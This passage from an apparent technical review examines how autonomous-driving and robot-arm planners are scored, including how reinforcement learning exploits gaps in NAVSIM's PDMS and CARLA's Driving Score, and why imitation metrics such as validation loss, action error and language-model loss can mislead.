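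On 36 long CARLA routes with dangerous situations built in, CaRL had a Driving Score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach. PlanT, an imitation planner that learned from a rule-based expert called PDM-Lite, scored about 62. CaRL hit other vehicles and pedestrians less often than PlanT, but completed less of the route (82% against 96%), partly because it missed motorway exits. PDM-Lite scored 73, but it has an unrealistic advantage because it gets data from the simulator on which dangerous situation is coming and has special rules for each.

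On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 in non-reactive traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, the best planner in the comparison trained only by imitation, scored 89.6 and 82.7. CaRL's larger lead in reactive traffic makes sense, since it was trained by driving and Diffusion Planner was trained only on recordings. The rule-based PDM-Closed was slightly ahead of CaRL at 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL only in simulation with perfect perception.

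### DriveZero: copying a planner that learned by trial and error

A planner for real cars usually has to work from sensors, but practising with realistic camera images takes far more computing power than practising with simple drawings. In *DriveZero* (2026), Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues at Xiaomi's electric-car division therefore first trained a "teacher", DriveRL, by reinforcement learning with exact information about the scene. They then trained a camera planner, DriveZero, to reproduce the teacher's paths.

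The result is free of human demonstrations only in a limited sense, because DriveRL practises in 922,703 scenes from nuPlan's recordings, and its goals during training are points that the human driver later reached. DriveZero itself still learns by minimising distance to a path, but the path is the teacher's instead of the human's. Two features limit the usual problems with this method. DriveZero proposes 64 paths, and training moves only the closest one towards the teacher's, so it doesn't have to average different manoeuvres. A separate part of the network learns to predict the components of PDMS for each proposal and uses these predictions to pick the best one.

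DriveRL scored higher than the replayed human path on every nuPlan test the researchers ran. On NAVSIM, DriveZero matched the human drivers' PDMS of 94.8, and DriveZero-Scale, a version trained with extra simulated scenes, reached 95.3. DriveZero-Scale beat the human score because it made more progress, not because it drove more safely. It scored 92.5 for progress, compared with 87.5 for the human drivers. It scored 99.2 for avoiding collisions and 99.4 for staying on the road, while the human drivers scored 100 on both. In *DriveZero*'s illustrated examples, the human hesitates or waits although the road ahead looks clear, while the planner drives on.

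An ablation tested whether DriveRL's paths are better to copy than human ones. The same camera planner scored a PDMS of 93.9 when trained on human paths and 93.6 when trained on DriveRL's. DriveRL's paths did better, at 94.4, only when the researchers also gave DriveRL alternative goals in the same scene, such as turning where the human had gone straight. The benefit apparently came from more varied examples, which recordings cannot supply because each contains only one drive. All three versions of the planner learned to select paths by predicted PDMS, which probably explains why even the one trained on human paths scored far above DriveDPO's imitation-only planner.

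The camera planner did less well around difficult traffic in HUGSIM. DriveZero had a higher average HD-Score than UniAD (39.4 against 32.7), but it scored lower at the second-hardest level (16.0 against 20.6). Only the version with extra simulated scenes beat UniAD there, with 24.7. The researchers have also used DriveRL to drive a small number of real cars, relying on the cars' own perception systems, but they provide a demonstration video and no collision statistics.

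### Textbook planners on a learned planner's perception

Planners with hand-written rules need no demonstrations, but they got their best results on nuPlan with perfect information about their surroundings. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) tested whether they can work with the imperfect perception of a camera-based system. He built sixteen planners by combining four standard ways of finding a path with four ways of deciding how to drive along it. In HUGSIM, he kept UniAD's perception and replaced only its planner.

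The best combination starts with hybrid A\*, which searches for the lowest-penalty path that a car can physically follow. Stationary objects that UniAD detects block parts of the search area, so the path goes around them. An optimiser then adjusts steering and speed over the next three seconds, checking the car's planned position at each moment against the predicted positions of other road users. A stationary car affects the plan as soon as UniAD detects it, no matter how rare such cars were in any training data.

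This textbook planner had an HD-Score of 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's learned planner. In the 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31 and the textbook planner hit it in 13. The gain was largest in scenarios where the two planners drove at similar speeds, so caution doesn't explain it.

The shared perception system also helps locate the fault. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route using the same detections, so the information needed to avoid the crash was available. Cercola and colleagues similarly found that Alpamayo 1.5 had detected obstacles its plans ran into. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and Look's results don't show whether perception or planning was at fault.

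The next table gives HD-Scores by difficulty. The medium and hard levels contain the standing, slow and oncoming cars, while most cars at the extreme level steer toward the planner's car. WA-JEPA is a learned planner from 2026. DriveZero-Scale's results come from a different version of the simulator, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
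| UniAD's planner | 63.2 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 9.6 |
| Hybrid A\* with optimiser | 71.0 | 48.3 | 34.8 | 13.0 |
| WA-JEPA | 79.8 | 55.6 | 30.6 | 13.6 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 81.9 | 60.5 | 24.7 | 27.6 |

The textbook planner has the highest score at the hard level but trails both newer learned planners at every other level. It has no advantage against cars that steer at it, because UniAD does not predict the turn. In bends, it leaves its route more often than UniAD's planner does, because UniAD's estimate of the road there often omits the branch the car should take. Its scores are inflated in one respect, because HUGSIM does not deduct points for driving in the oncoming lane, which is often the easiest way around a stopped car.

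Seven of the sixteen combinations did worse than UniAD's planner, so hand-written rules don't guarantee better driving. On nuPlan, with perfect perception, the best combination chooses among sampled paths near the centre of the route. It scored 90.0 in non-reactive traffic and 90.4 in reactive traffic, slightly below CaRL. The combination that did best in HUGSIM scored only 81.6 and 84.0 on nuPlan, partly because its searched paths cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises but HUGSIM does not.

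Look also measured how far the sixteen planners' paths were from human ones on nuScenes. Planners with lower error tended to have higher HD-Scores, but the rank correlation was only about 0.38, too weak to rule out chance with sixteen planners. The winner in HUGSIM ranked sixth on error, with 0.87 m. The planner with the lowest error, 0.74 m, had an HD-Score of 34.9, almost 7 points below the winner's.

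## When the safety score becomes the training target

PDMS began as a way to grade planners, but developers soon started using it to train them. The first NAVSIM competition, in 2024, drew 463 entries from 143 teams. According to *NAVSIM*, the winning planner learned to predict the parts of PDMS for many sampled paths. It then chose a path by combining these predictions with a score for similarity to human driving. ReCogDrive and DriveDPO later used PDMS itself in training.

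The benchmark's designers replaced displacement error because it penalises safe plans that differ from the human's, and because planners that receive no data about the car's surroundings can do well on it. They adopted the formula that PDM-Closed uses to choose among its own plans, including its weights for progress, time to collision and comfort. When they tried equal weights, the top three places in the competition stayed the same, so the exact weights seem to matter little for ranking existing planners. This test doesn't show how planners would drive after being trained to raise the score.

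*NAVSIM* acknowledges that PDMS ignores some traffic rules, including those on stop signs and traffic lights.

### Wrong-way driving, rough plans and barriers

NAVSIM also calculates whether the car drives against the direction of traffic, but gives this a weight of zero in PDMS. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this omission by taking paths that follow the centre of the route and shifting them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m without changing the speed. They kept 42 pairs, from 37 difficult scenes, in which both paths avoided collisions, stayed on the road, made almost equal progress and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort.

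The wrong-way paths ran an average of 8.80 m against traffic, yet the average PDMS differed by only 0.000019 on a scale from 0 to 1. If driving direction had been a multiplying term, they would have scored 0.797 lower. No oncoming vehicle came close enough in these four-second scenes to affect the other terms, but on a real road one might.

The comfort term counts towards PDMS, but only as pass or fail. Zhu and colleagues checked 291,504 plans on the ordinary test scenes, and 410 of them (0.14%) failed the comfort term. One of the term's six checks can't fail, because the simulated car's sideways acceleration is always recorded as zero.

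Many different plans therefore get the same score. DiffusionDriveV2, which adds reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, chooses from 800 candidate paths. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of about 147 in each tie. The tied candidates included both smooth and zigzagging paths.

PDMS also treats static objects, such as barriers, more leniently than road users. Suppose a plan covers as much distance as PDM-Closed could safely have covered, and passes the comfort and time-to-collision checks, but hits a barrier. The no-collision term is 0.5. NAVSIM also multiplies the car's progress by this term before comparing it with PDM-Closed's, so the progress term is 0.5 too:

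$$\mathrm{PDMS}=0.5\times1\times\frac{5\times0.5+5\times1+2\times1}{12}\approx0.40$$

The same plan would score 1 without the collision. Hitting the barrier lowers the score by 0.60, and hitting a cyclist would lower it to 0.

These values matter when a planner is unsure what is ahead. Suppose a car is stopped and there may be an obstacle ahead that PDM-Closed would drive around. Staying put scores 7/12, or 0.58, while driving straight on scores 1 if the road is clear. If the possible obstacle is a pedestrian, driving on has the higher expected score as long as the probability that someone is there is below 42%. For a barrier, the threshold is 69%. A planner trained only to maximise expected PDMS would therefore accept a 40% chance of hitting a pedestrian, which no careful driver would do.

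### What changed after reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues compared published planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive, Qwen-Drive and NoRD all build on models that process images and text. The 2B and 8B versions of ReCogDrive have about 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. All measures except jitter run from 0 to 1. Jitter adds up the abrupt changes of direction in a plan, so lower is better.

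| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | Driving direction | Jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.993 → 0.982 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.994 → 0.989 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.996 → 0.995 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive, version 1 → 2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.994 → 0.985 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
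| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.967 → 0.982 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Outside intersections, a plan fails the lane-keeping check if the car stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds. ReCogDrive-2B's drop from 0.860 to 0.802 means it failed in about 700 more of the 12,146 test scenes. Some of these departures may be sensible, for example to give a cyclist more room. But ReCogDrive's reward was PDMS, which has no lane-keeping term, so training did not directly reward the planner for staying near the lane centre.

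NoRD also trained on PDMS, but improved on nearly everything Zhu and colleagues measured. It can only choose from a fixed list of paths derived from human driving, which may have kept its plans reasonable. It also had more room to improve, since even after reinforcement learning its PDMS was lower than the other four planners' starting scores. Zhu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091, although its plans became slightly slower and shorter. The rise came almost entirely from failing less often, which is a real improvement. PDMS counts progress as zero in any scene where the car leaves the road or hits a road user, and the share of scenes without such a failure rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. In the scenes without a failure, average progress hardly changed, from 0.846 to 0.847.

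### The controller between the plan and the score

An obvious fix for the comfort term would be to replace pass or fail with a continuous score. Zhu and colleagues tried three such scores on difficult scenes, and DiffusionDriveV2 kept 65% to 98% of its PDMS lead over the first version, even though its plans zigzag far more.

The repair has so little effect partly because NAVSIM scores the simulated car's motion, not the plan, and the controller smooths out much of the plan's roughness. Reinforcement learning raised the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

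The reverse test led to the same conclusion. Smoothing DiffusionDriveV2's plans by averaging each waypoint with its two neighbours removed about 70% of the jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. Training on PDMS therefore does little to encourage smooth plans.

Real cars also have controllers, which may be able to handle a rough plan. To test how much the gains depended on the controller, Zhu and colleagues ran the planners in closed loop on 288 scenes chosen because another planner had failed in them. Each run lasted four seconds, with a new plan every half second.

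In the controller runs, a simulated controller drove the car along each plan, as in NAVSIM. In the playback runs, the simulator moved the car to its exact planned position half a second ahead, at the planned speed. The scenes, the scoring and each planner's first plan were the same in both. The table shows PDMS before and after reinforcement learning.

| Planner | With controller | With playback |
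|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | 0.688 → 0.452 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | 0.690 → 0.490 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | 0.787 → 0.398 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | 0.516 → 0.672 |

Qwen-Drive gained 0.136 with the controller and lost 0.388 with playback. The number of scenes in which it left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller but rose from 26 to 111 with playback. Its no-collision score rose from 0.95 to 0.98 with the controller but fell from 0.96 to 0.75 with playback. This reversal occurred even though Qwen-Drive's reward had included closeness to the human path as well as driving scores.

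The damage came from repeated planning. When the researchers kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole run, switching from the controller to playback lowered the score of the version with reinforcement learning by only 0.005.

With repeated planning, the car's speed kept climbing. Each plan can include a slowdown that the next plan cancels. Suppose a plan has the car at 7 m/s after half a second and 6.5 m/s after a full second. Playback brings the car to 7 m/s, and the next plan starts from there, but it has the car at 9 m/s half a second later instead of 6.5 m/s.

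In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of Qwen-Drive's plans after reinforcement learning slowed down between the half-second and one-second marks. Yet in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had set for the same moment. In one scene, the car went from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. With the controller, these upward revisions averaged 0.58 m/s instead of 2.17 m/s.

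### What the reversal means for real cars

Playback isn't a realistic model of a car, because a real car has mass and cannot jump to whatever speed and position its planner outputs. The playback results therefore do not predict that Qwen-Drive would leave a real road. The simulated controller is more realistic, and three of the planners that failed with playback drove better with this controller after reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues accept that a planner working well with the controller is not a fault in the benchmark.

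The experiment shows that a gain in PDMS may depend on the controller as well as the planner. A developer who moves a planner to a car with a different controller would need to test it again. Real controllers differ from both simulated versions, so the gains could persist, shrink or reverse. All the runs were also short, other road users replayed their recorded movements, and the researchers make no claim about performance on real roads.

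Some gains carry over to longer drives. After reinforcement learning, Plan-R1, a planner for nuPlan, had higher closed-loop scores over 15-second drives with a controller, rising from 0.855 to 0.889 in non-reactive traffic and from 0.810 to 0.877 in reactive traffic. It left the road less often and made more progress, but its collision score did not clearly change and its peak jerk rose.

### Stopping early to raise CARLA's Driving Score

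Closed-loop scores can also have loopholes. CARLA's Driving Score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that a planner can score higher on long routes by stopping early.

Let $L$ be the route's length in kilometres, $x$ the fraction that the car completes and $I$ the average penalty factor per kilometre. The expected score is approximately

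$$\mathrm{DS}(x)=100\,x\,I^{xL}$$

Completion grows in proportion to distance, but the penalties multiply with every kilometre. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best place to stop:

$$x_{\max}=-\frac{1}{L\ln I}$$

Zimmerlin and colleagues' planner, TransFuser++, had an estimated $I$ of 0.43 on routes averaging about 10.3 km. It would therefore get its highest expected score, about 4.2, by stopping after 1.18 km, or 11.5% of the route. Driving the full route would give an expected score of about 0.02.

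On routes of this length, stopping early helps any planner with $I$ below 0.907. A planner with no other infractions would fall below that value if it hit a vehicle more than about once every 5 km. The researchers programmed their own competition entry to stop after 1.5 km, and it came second among planners that used sensors. In a separate evaluation on public routes, stopping early raised TransFuser++'s average score from 0.96 to 5.10, although the planner completed 11% of the route instead of 69%.

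Stopping early to raise the score is adversarial Goodhart, and Zimmerlin and colleagues say that it doesn't make the planner drive better. They propose multiplying route completion by the penalty per kilometre, $I$, instead of by all the accumulated penalties. The expected score is then $100xI$, which always rises with distance. When they rescored TransFuser++ this way, with heavier penalties to keep the scores in a similar range, the full drive scored 4.94 and the early stop 2.27.

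The loophole hardly affects Bench2Drive, where routes are about 150 m long. By the same formula, stopping early would help there only if $I$ were below about 0.001.

### What NAVSIM's second version repairs

The extended score, EPDMS, adds some of the behaviour that PDMS omits. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives its terms and weights:

$$\text{no-collision}\times\text{on-road}\times\text{direction}\times\text{lights}\times\frac{5P+5T+2K+2H+2E}{16}$$

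Here $P$ is progress, $T$ time to collision and $K$ lane keeping. $H$, history comfort, applies the comfort limits to the car's recorded past motion and simulated motion together. $E$, extended comfort, checks whether consecutive plans lead to similar acceleration and turning. A car that drives more than 6 m against traffic within a second now scores 0 for the scene.

EPDMS makes an exception for rules that the human driver also broke. If the human crossed into the oncoming lane to pass a parked van, the direction term counts as 1 for the planner. This avoids penalising a reasonable manoeuvre, but it also excuses a planner that stays in the oncoming lane longer than necessary. *DriveFuture* (2026) separately reports EPDMS results from before and after a correction to this exception, so older and newer scores may not be comparable.

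*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) describes the no-collision term as having the same meaning as in the first version, so hitting a barrier still lowers the score less than hitting a road user.

NAVSIM's second version also tests what happens after the first plan. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. Before any planner takes the test, software generates camera images from positions that a car might reach by leaving the human's path. The planner first plans in the original scene, then again in these follow-up scenes. Follow-up scenes near the end of its first plan get more weight:

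$$\text{combined score}=s_1\sum_j w_j\,s_{2,j}$$

Suppose a planner scores 0.9 in the original scene, then 0.8 and 0 in two follow-up scenes with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The weighted average of the follow-up scores is 0.6, so the combined score is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The method therefore penalizes a planner that does well only from the human's position, and it doesn't have to render images while the planner drives. Cao and colleagues report that this method explains about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores ($R^2=0.8$), compared with 70% for the best earlier open-loop method.

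Zhu and colleagues checked whether the gains from reinforcement learning hold under the new rules. The table shows the change in each score on the same 450 difficult scenes. The third column gives the planners' results in 5,462 follow-up scenes.

| Planner | PDMS | EPDMS, original scenes | EPDMS, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.105 | +0.077 | −0.008 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.079 | +0.060 | −0.008 |
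| Qwen-Drive | +0.063 | +0.062 | +0.003 |
| NoRD | +0.152 | +0.145 | +0.079 |

Most of each gain remained when only the formula changed. In the two-stage test, only NoRD clearly improved, and the other three changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

Part of the loss comes from extended comfort, where ReCogDrive-2B's score fell from 0.764 to 0.329 in the original scenes because its consecutive plans were no longer consistent with each other. Safety also improved less in the follow-up scenes. Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's on-road score by 0.080 in the original scenes but by only 0.005 in the follow-up scenes. It had learned to stay on the road mainly from positions like those in its training data. NoRD's on-road improvement in the follow-up scenes was about two-thirds as large as in the original scenes.

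Adding a term to the training target can protect the behaviour that term measures. TOAD leaves the network unchanged and searches for a higher-scoring plan at each moment. When Zhu and colleagues followed the candidate with the highest predicted PDMS, one round of search raised the actual PDMS by 0.008 but lowered the direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. A version that searches by the components of the new score, including direction, raised the direction score slightly, from 0.9933 to 0.9944. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

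### Why optimising a proxy can help before it hurts

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) give a geometric explanation in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The policy's total reward is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and the possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

Inside the solid, training can move the policy in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that still raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

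A two-dimensional example shows the turn. Let $x$ be a planner's progress on a narrow street and $y$ its clearance from parked cars. Neither can be negative, and the street limits their sum to 1. The proxy puts too much weight on progress:

$$\text{proxy}=2x+y\qquad\qquad\text{true reward}=x+2y$$

A poor planner starts at $x=0$, $y=0$. Training first improves both progress ($x$) and clearance ($y$), until the planner reaches the limit at $x=\tfrac23$, $y=\tfrac13$. The proxy is then 1.67 and the true reward 1.33. From there, the planner can gain progress only by giving up clearance. It ends at $x=1$, $y=0$, where the proxy has risen to 2 and the true reward has fallen to 1.

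NoRD may have improved so broadly partly because it began with many failures that it could correct without doing worse elsewhere. The stronger planners may already have been close to the point where improving on one measure meant doing worse on another. Zhu and colleagues mostly compared planners before and after training, so their results don't show whether the stronger planners improved at first and then got worse.

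Optimising a proxy does not always make the true reward decline. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments on small artificial tasks, such as crossing a grid, and found that the true reward fell below an earlier peak in 19.3% of them. The experiments differed in the task, the strength of the optimisation and how far the proxy was from the true reward.

The proposed remedy is to stop training before the true reward can start to fall. The developer needs an upper bound, $\theta$, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. A training step is safe if its angle to the proxy is below $90^\circ-\theta$, because it then raises every reward that could be the true one. In the street example, the angle between the two rewards is about 37 degrees, so the cutoff is about 53 degrees. A step along the street's limit is at 72 degrees to the proxy, so training would stop before taking it, exactly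 where the true reward peaks.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, early stopping prevented the decline every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average. The method stops training early because it has to prevent a decline for every possible true reward within the allowed angle, including ones that further training would have increased.

Nobody has measured the angle between PDMS and good driving, so developers can't apply the rule directly. They could instead save copies of a planner during training and test each one on something outside the reward, such as the inserted obstacles that Theodoridis and colleagues used. This test would lack the rule's mathematical guarantee, and it would become another proxy if developers used it to choose among many copies.

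## Whether the same failure appears in robot arms and language models

Researchers train many robot arms in the same way as driving planners. A person steers the arm remotely while it picks up a cup or inserts a plug, and a network learns to reproduce the person's actions. Testing the network on a real arm takes minutes per attempt, and someone has to put the objects back each time. Measuring how well the network predicts demonstrations left out of its training takes much less time and work. The validation loss measures this with the same loss function used in training. The action error measures the difference between the network's movements and the person's, and is the robot counterpart of displacement error.

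### Choosing a network by its validation loss

In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) measured how much this shortcut hurts performance. For each simulated task, they trained networks on 200 demonstrations by one experienced operator. They saved versions at regular intervals during training and tested each version 50 times on the task. The table gives success rates for a network with a memory of recent observations, averaged over three training runs. In the first task, an arm places a square nut on a rod. In the second, two arms pass a hammer between them and put it in a bin.

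| Task and input | Lowest validation loss (%) | Last version (%) | Best version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nut, exact object positions | 7.3 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Nut, camera images | 35.3 | 64.7 | 82.0 |
| Hammer, exact object positions | 4.0 | 59.3 | 71.3 |
| Hammer, camera images | 0.0 | 58.7 | 72.0 |

Keeping the last version worked far better than choosing by validation loss. The best version's figures are slightly inflated because the highest of many noisy results is partly luck, but luck cannot explain a gap between 4% and 71%. A larger validation set didn't help. When the researchers set aside 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10%, the version with the lowest loss placed the nut in 2.7% of attempts and the best version in 80.7%. The loss reached its lowest point early in training, but the success rate kept rising long afterwards.

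Newer systems have the same problem. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained π0.5 to move a chess king between two named squares. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They tested each model on 1,000 simulated attempts. When they trained on 100 demonstrations, the validation loss was lowest after about 2,000 updates, when the success rate was still zero. By the end of training, the loss had more than doubled, but the success rate had risen to 10%.

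Action error fell steadily during training, but it could not be used to distinguish good models from bad ones. After about 79,000 updates, it was between 22 and 24 mm for all five training-set sizes, while success rates ranged from 8% to 48%. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) similarly reports that a better way of representing actions reduced prediction error, but that a real UR5 arm still drifted or stalled in tests.

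Validation loss can mislead partly for a reason that doesn't apply to displacement error. Many recent robot networks, including π0.5, generate movements by diffusion or a related method called flow matching. Their training loss measures how well they repair a demonstration after the training program has added noise to it, not the quality of the movement they finally produce. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) found that the validation loss of such networks rose two- to fivefold during training while their action error stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) reports that using more steps to generate each movement improved performance without lowering the validation loss. Action error is therefore fairer to compare with displacement error in driving.

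### An arm that never starts

Cowling trained four kinds of network on 12 to 200 demonstrations of an inexpensive arm picking up a green ball and dropping it in a basket, then tested them in 930 attempts on the real arm. One version of a network called Diffusion Policy had the lowest action error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of its 110 attempts. In 96% of its attempts, the arm never left its starting position.

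The operator often paused before moving, and during a pause the correct prediction is to hold still. A network can learn from those frames that a stationary arm stays stationary. Cowling compares this with the inertia problem, in which a driving network stops and never starts again. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal the fault, because the operator always moves eventually. When Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, but the action error did not reflect this improvement.

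For two vision-language-action models, action error reflected how well the arm did the task once it started moving, but not whether it started moving. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA and π0.5 had nearly equal errors (4.98 and 5.11 in the arm's joint units), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and π0.5 in 73%. Among attempts in which the arm started moving, SmolVLA succeeded in 71% and π0.5 in 73%.

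Across all five versions Cowling compared at 200 demonstrations, lower error went with *lower* success (a rank correlation of 0.90 between error and success). The comparison is unfair to some versions, because errors grow with time and the study measured error over 24 steps for Diffusion Policy but over 100 for another network, ACT. The room was also dimmer than during the demonstrations. In brighter light, the Diffusion Policy networks that had started in 2 of 50 attempts started in 16 of 50, so the pauses were only part of the cause. All these results come from one task and one arm.

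Information about the past had mixed effects on robot arms. In Mandlekar and colleagues' hammer task with exact object positions, a network with memory succeeded in 71.3% of attempts, compared with 17.3% for one without. But adding gripper speed to the first network's inputs cut its success to 8.7%. The researchers suspect that it overfitted to information it didn't need. That would fit causal confusion, but they did not test whether the network was copying its own motion. With camera images, the same addition lowered success only from 72.0% to 64.7%.

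### Repeating a familiar movement

Models that control robot arms can miss a visible change in the scene, just as driving planners miss an inserted pedestrian. Most vision-language-action models succeed in over 95% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup and told the model to pick up the salad dressing, and the model grasped the soup. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) kept the scene the same and named a different object in the instruction, but in nearly all runs the models still went for the original object.

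A closed-loop test such as LIBERO, where the network acts, does not always expose this fault, because repeating a remembered movement works if the objects are where they were during training. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) therefore separates changes that usually leave the correct movement the same, such as rephrasing the instruction, from changes that require a new movement, such as swapping the objects' positions.

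*RageVLA* (2026) describes a network that receives a list of the objects on the table and their positions. The network succeeded in 96.5% of attempts in LIBERO's original layouts even without the list. VAD similarly lost little accuracy on nuScenes when its camera images were blank.

### When action error does rank robots correctly

Two studies on real robots support using action error as a measure. In *The Great March 100*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested three networks on ten tasks. Partial success is the share of a task's steps that the robot completes.

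| Network | Mean squared action error | Partial success (%) | Full success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 0.0047 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| π0 | 0.0033 | 32.1 | 4.4 |
| π0.5 | 0.0029 | 53.9 | 24.9 |

In *HEIR* (2026), three models also ranked in the same order on action error and on real tasks, with 41, 36 and 22 successes in 60 attempts each. Neither result is strong evidence alone, because each covers only three models, but together they are stronger. The drop in action error was a poor predictor of how much success improved. From π0 to π0.5, the error fell by 12% while full success rose more than fivefold.

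The networks in *The Great March 100* differed greatly in ability, partly because Diffusion Policy was trained from scratch while the other two had already been trained on other robot data. Action error may separate networks this unequal but fail to separate similar ones, as displacement error seems to do for planners.

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 versions of simulated robot networks. Among versions that differed only in length of training, ranking by action error perfectly matched ranking by success. Among those that differed in the amount of training data, the ranking was almost reversed, and the version with the lowest error succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the best. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier driving studies compared different models, whereas Waymo compared sizes of one model. The reversal in the robot study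 shows that action error can fail to predict success even when the design is fixed. But the group that differed in training data had only five versions, and in Cowling's study more data brought both lower error and more success.

Huang and colleagues use the example of a robot moving a bottle to explain the failures. The grasp has to be precise, but the robot can then carry the bottle along many different paths. Carrying takes longer and varies more, so it accounts for most of the average error. The researchers had an AI agent watch each demonstration and mark the moments that needed precision, then measured error only at those moments. Across all 27 versions, the rank correlation between error and success strengthened from −0.61 to −0.87. Their measure also allows for small differences in timing, so the choice of moments may not account for the whole improvement.

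Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, also try to stop one fatal error from disappearing in an average. Their score first sets a tolerance for each moment, based on how much successful demonstrations differ in similar situations. A movement within the tolerance $\eta$ gets a score of 1. If its deviation $\delta$ is larger, and the movement has only one component, the score is

$$p=e^{-(\delta/\eta-1)}$$

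The method multiplies the scores together step by step and averages the running product. In an invented ten-step task with a tolerance of 1 cm, network A errs by 3 cm at the third step, which makes it drop the object, and by 0.1 cm at each of the other nine. Network B errs by 1 cm at every step and succeeds. A has the lower mean squared error, 0.91 against 1.00. But A's score at the third step is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, and its running product stays at that value for the remaining steps, so its final score is about 0.31, while B's is 1.

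On eight simulated tasks, RACE had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with success, compared with 0.52 for validation loss and −0.22 for mean squared action error. A positive value here means that the measure ranks networks correctly. RACE would be difficult to use for driving in rare scenes, because its tolerance depends on having several good demonstrations of similar situations.

### Language models that copied a style

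Language models also learn largely by imitation, since their training raises the probability they assign to the next word in existing text. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, a form of distillation. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) examined open models trained to imitate commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the open models' style and instruction following but did much less for their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble noticing the difference.

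The misleading measure in that study was people's impression of an answer, not its distance from ChatGPT's. But the training loss has a weakness similar to displacement error's. Suppose an answer has 100 words, one of which is a date. Raising the probability of each of the other 99 words from 0.50 to 0.52 lowers the total loss by $99\ln(0.52/0.50)$, or about 3.9. Raising the probability of the correct date from 0.02 to 0.90 lowers it by $\ln(0.90/0.02)$, or about 3.8. Slightly better phrasing can therefore reduce the loss as much as learning the date.

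Imitation can pass on ability as well as style. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that smaller models became much better at mathematics after training on solutions written by its R1 model. These solutions included the reasoning as well as the answer, which may help because it gives the smaller model many examples of the steps a correct answer depends on. The 2023 result is therefore not evidence of a general limit on imitation.

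Language-model agents that do not copy an expert can also become worse at prediction while succeeding almost as often. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) reports that training an agent to predict the wrong observations in a text game lowered its prediction accuracy by 29.8%, but its first-attempt success rate by only 2.75 percentage points.

### When close imitation is enough

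Under Ross and Bagnell's bound, the performance shortfall from imitation errors can grow with the square of the task's length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that, under certain conditions, cloning with log loss can keep this shortfall from growing with length. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the expert's action.

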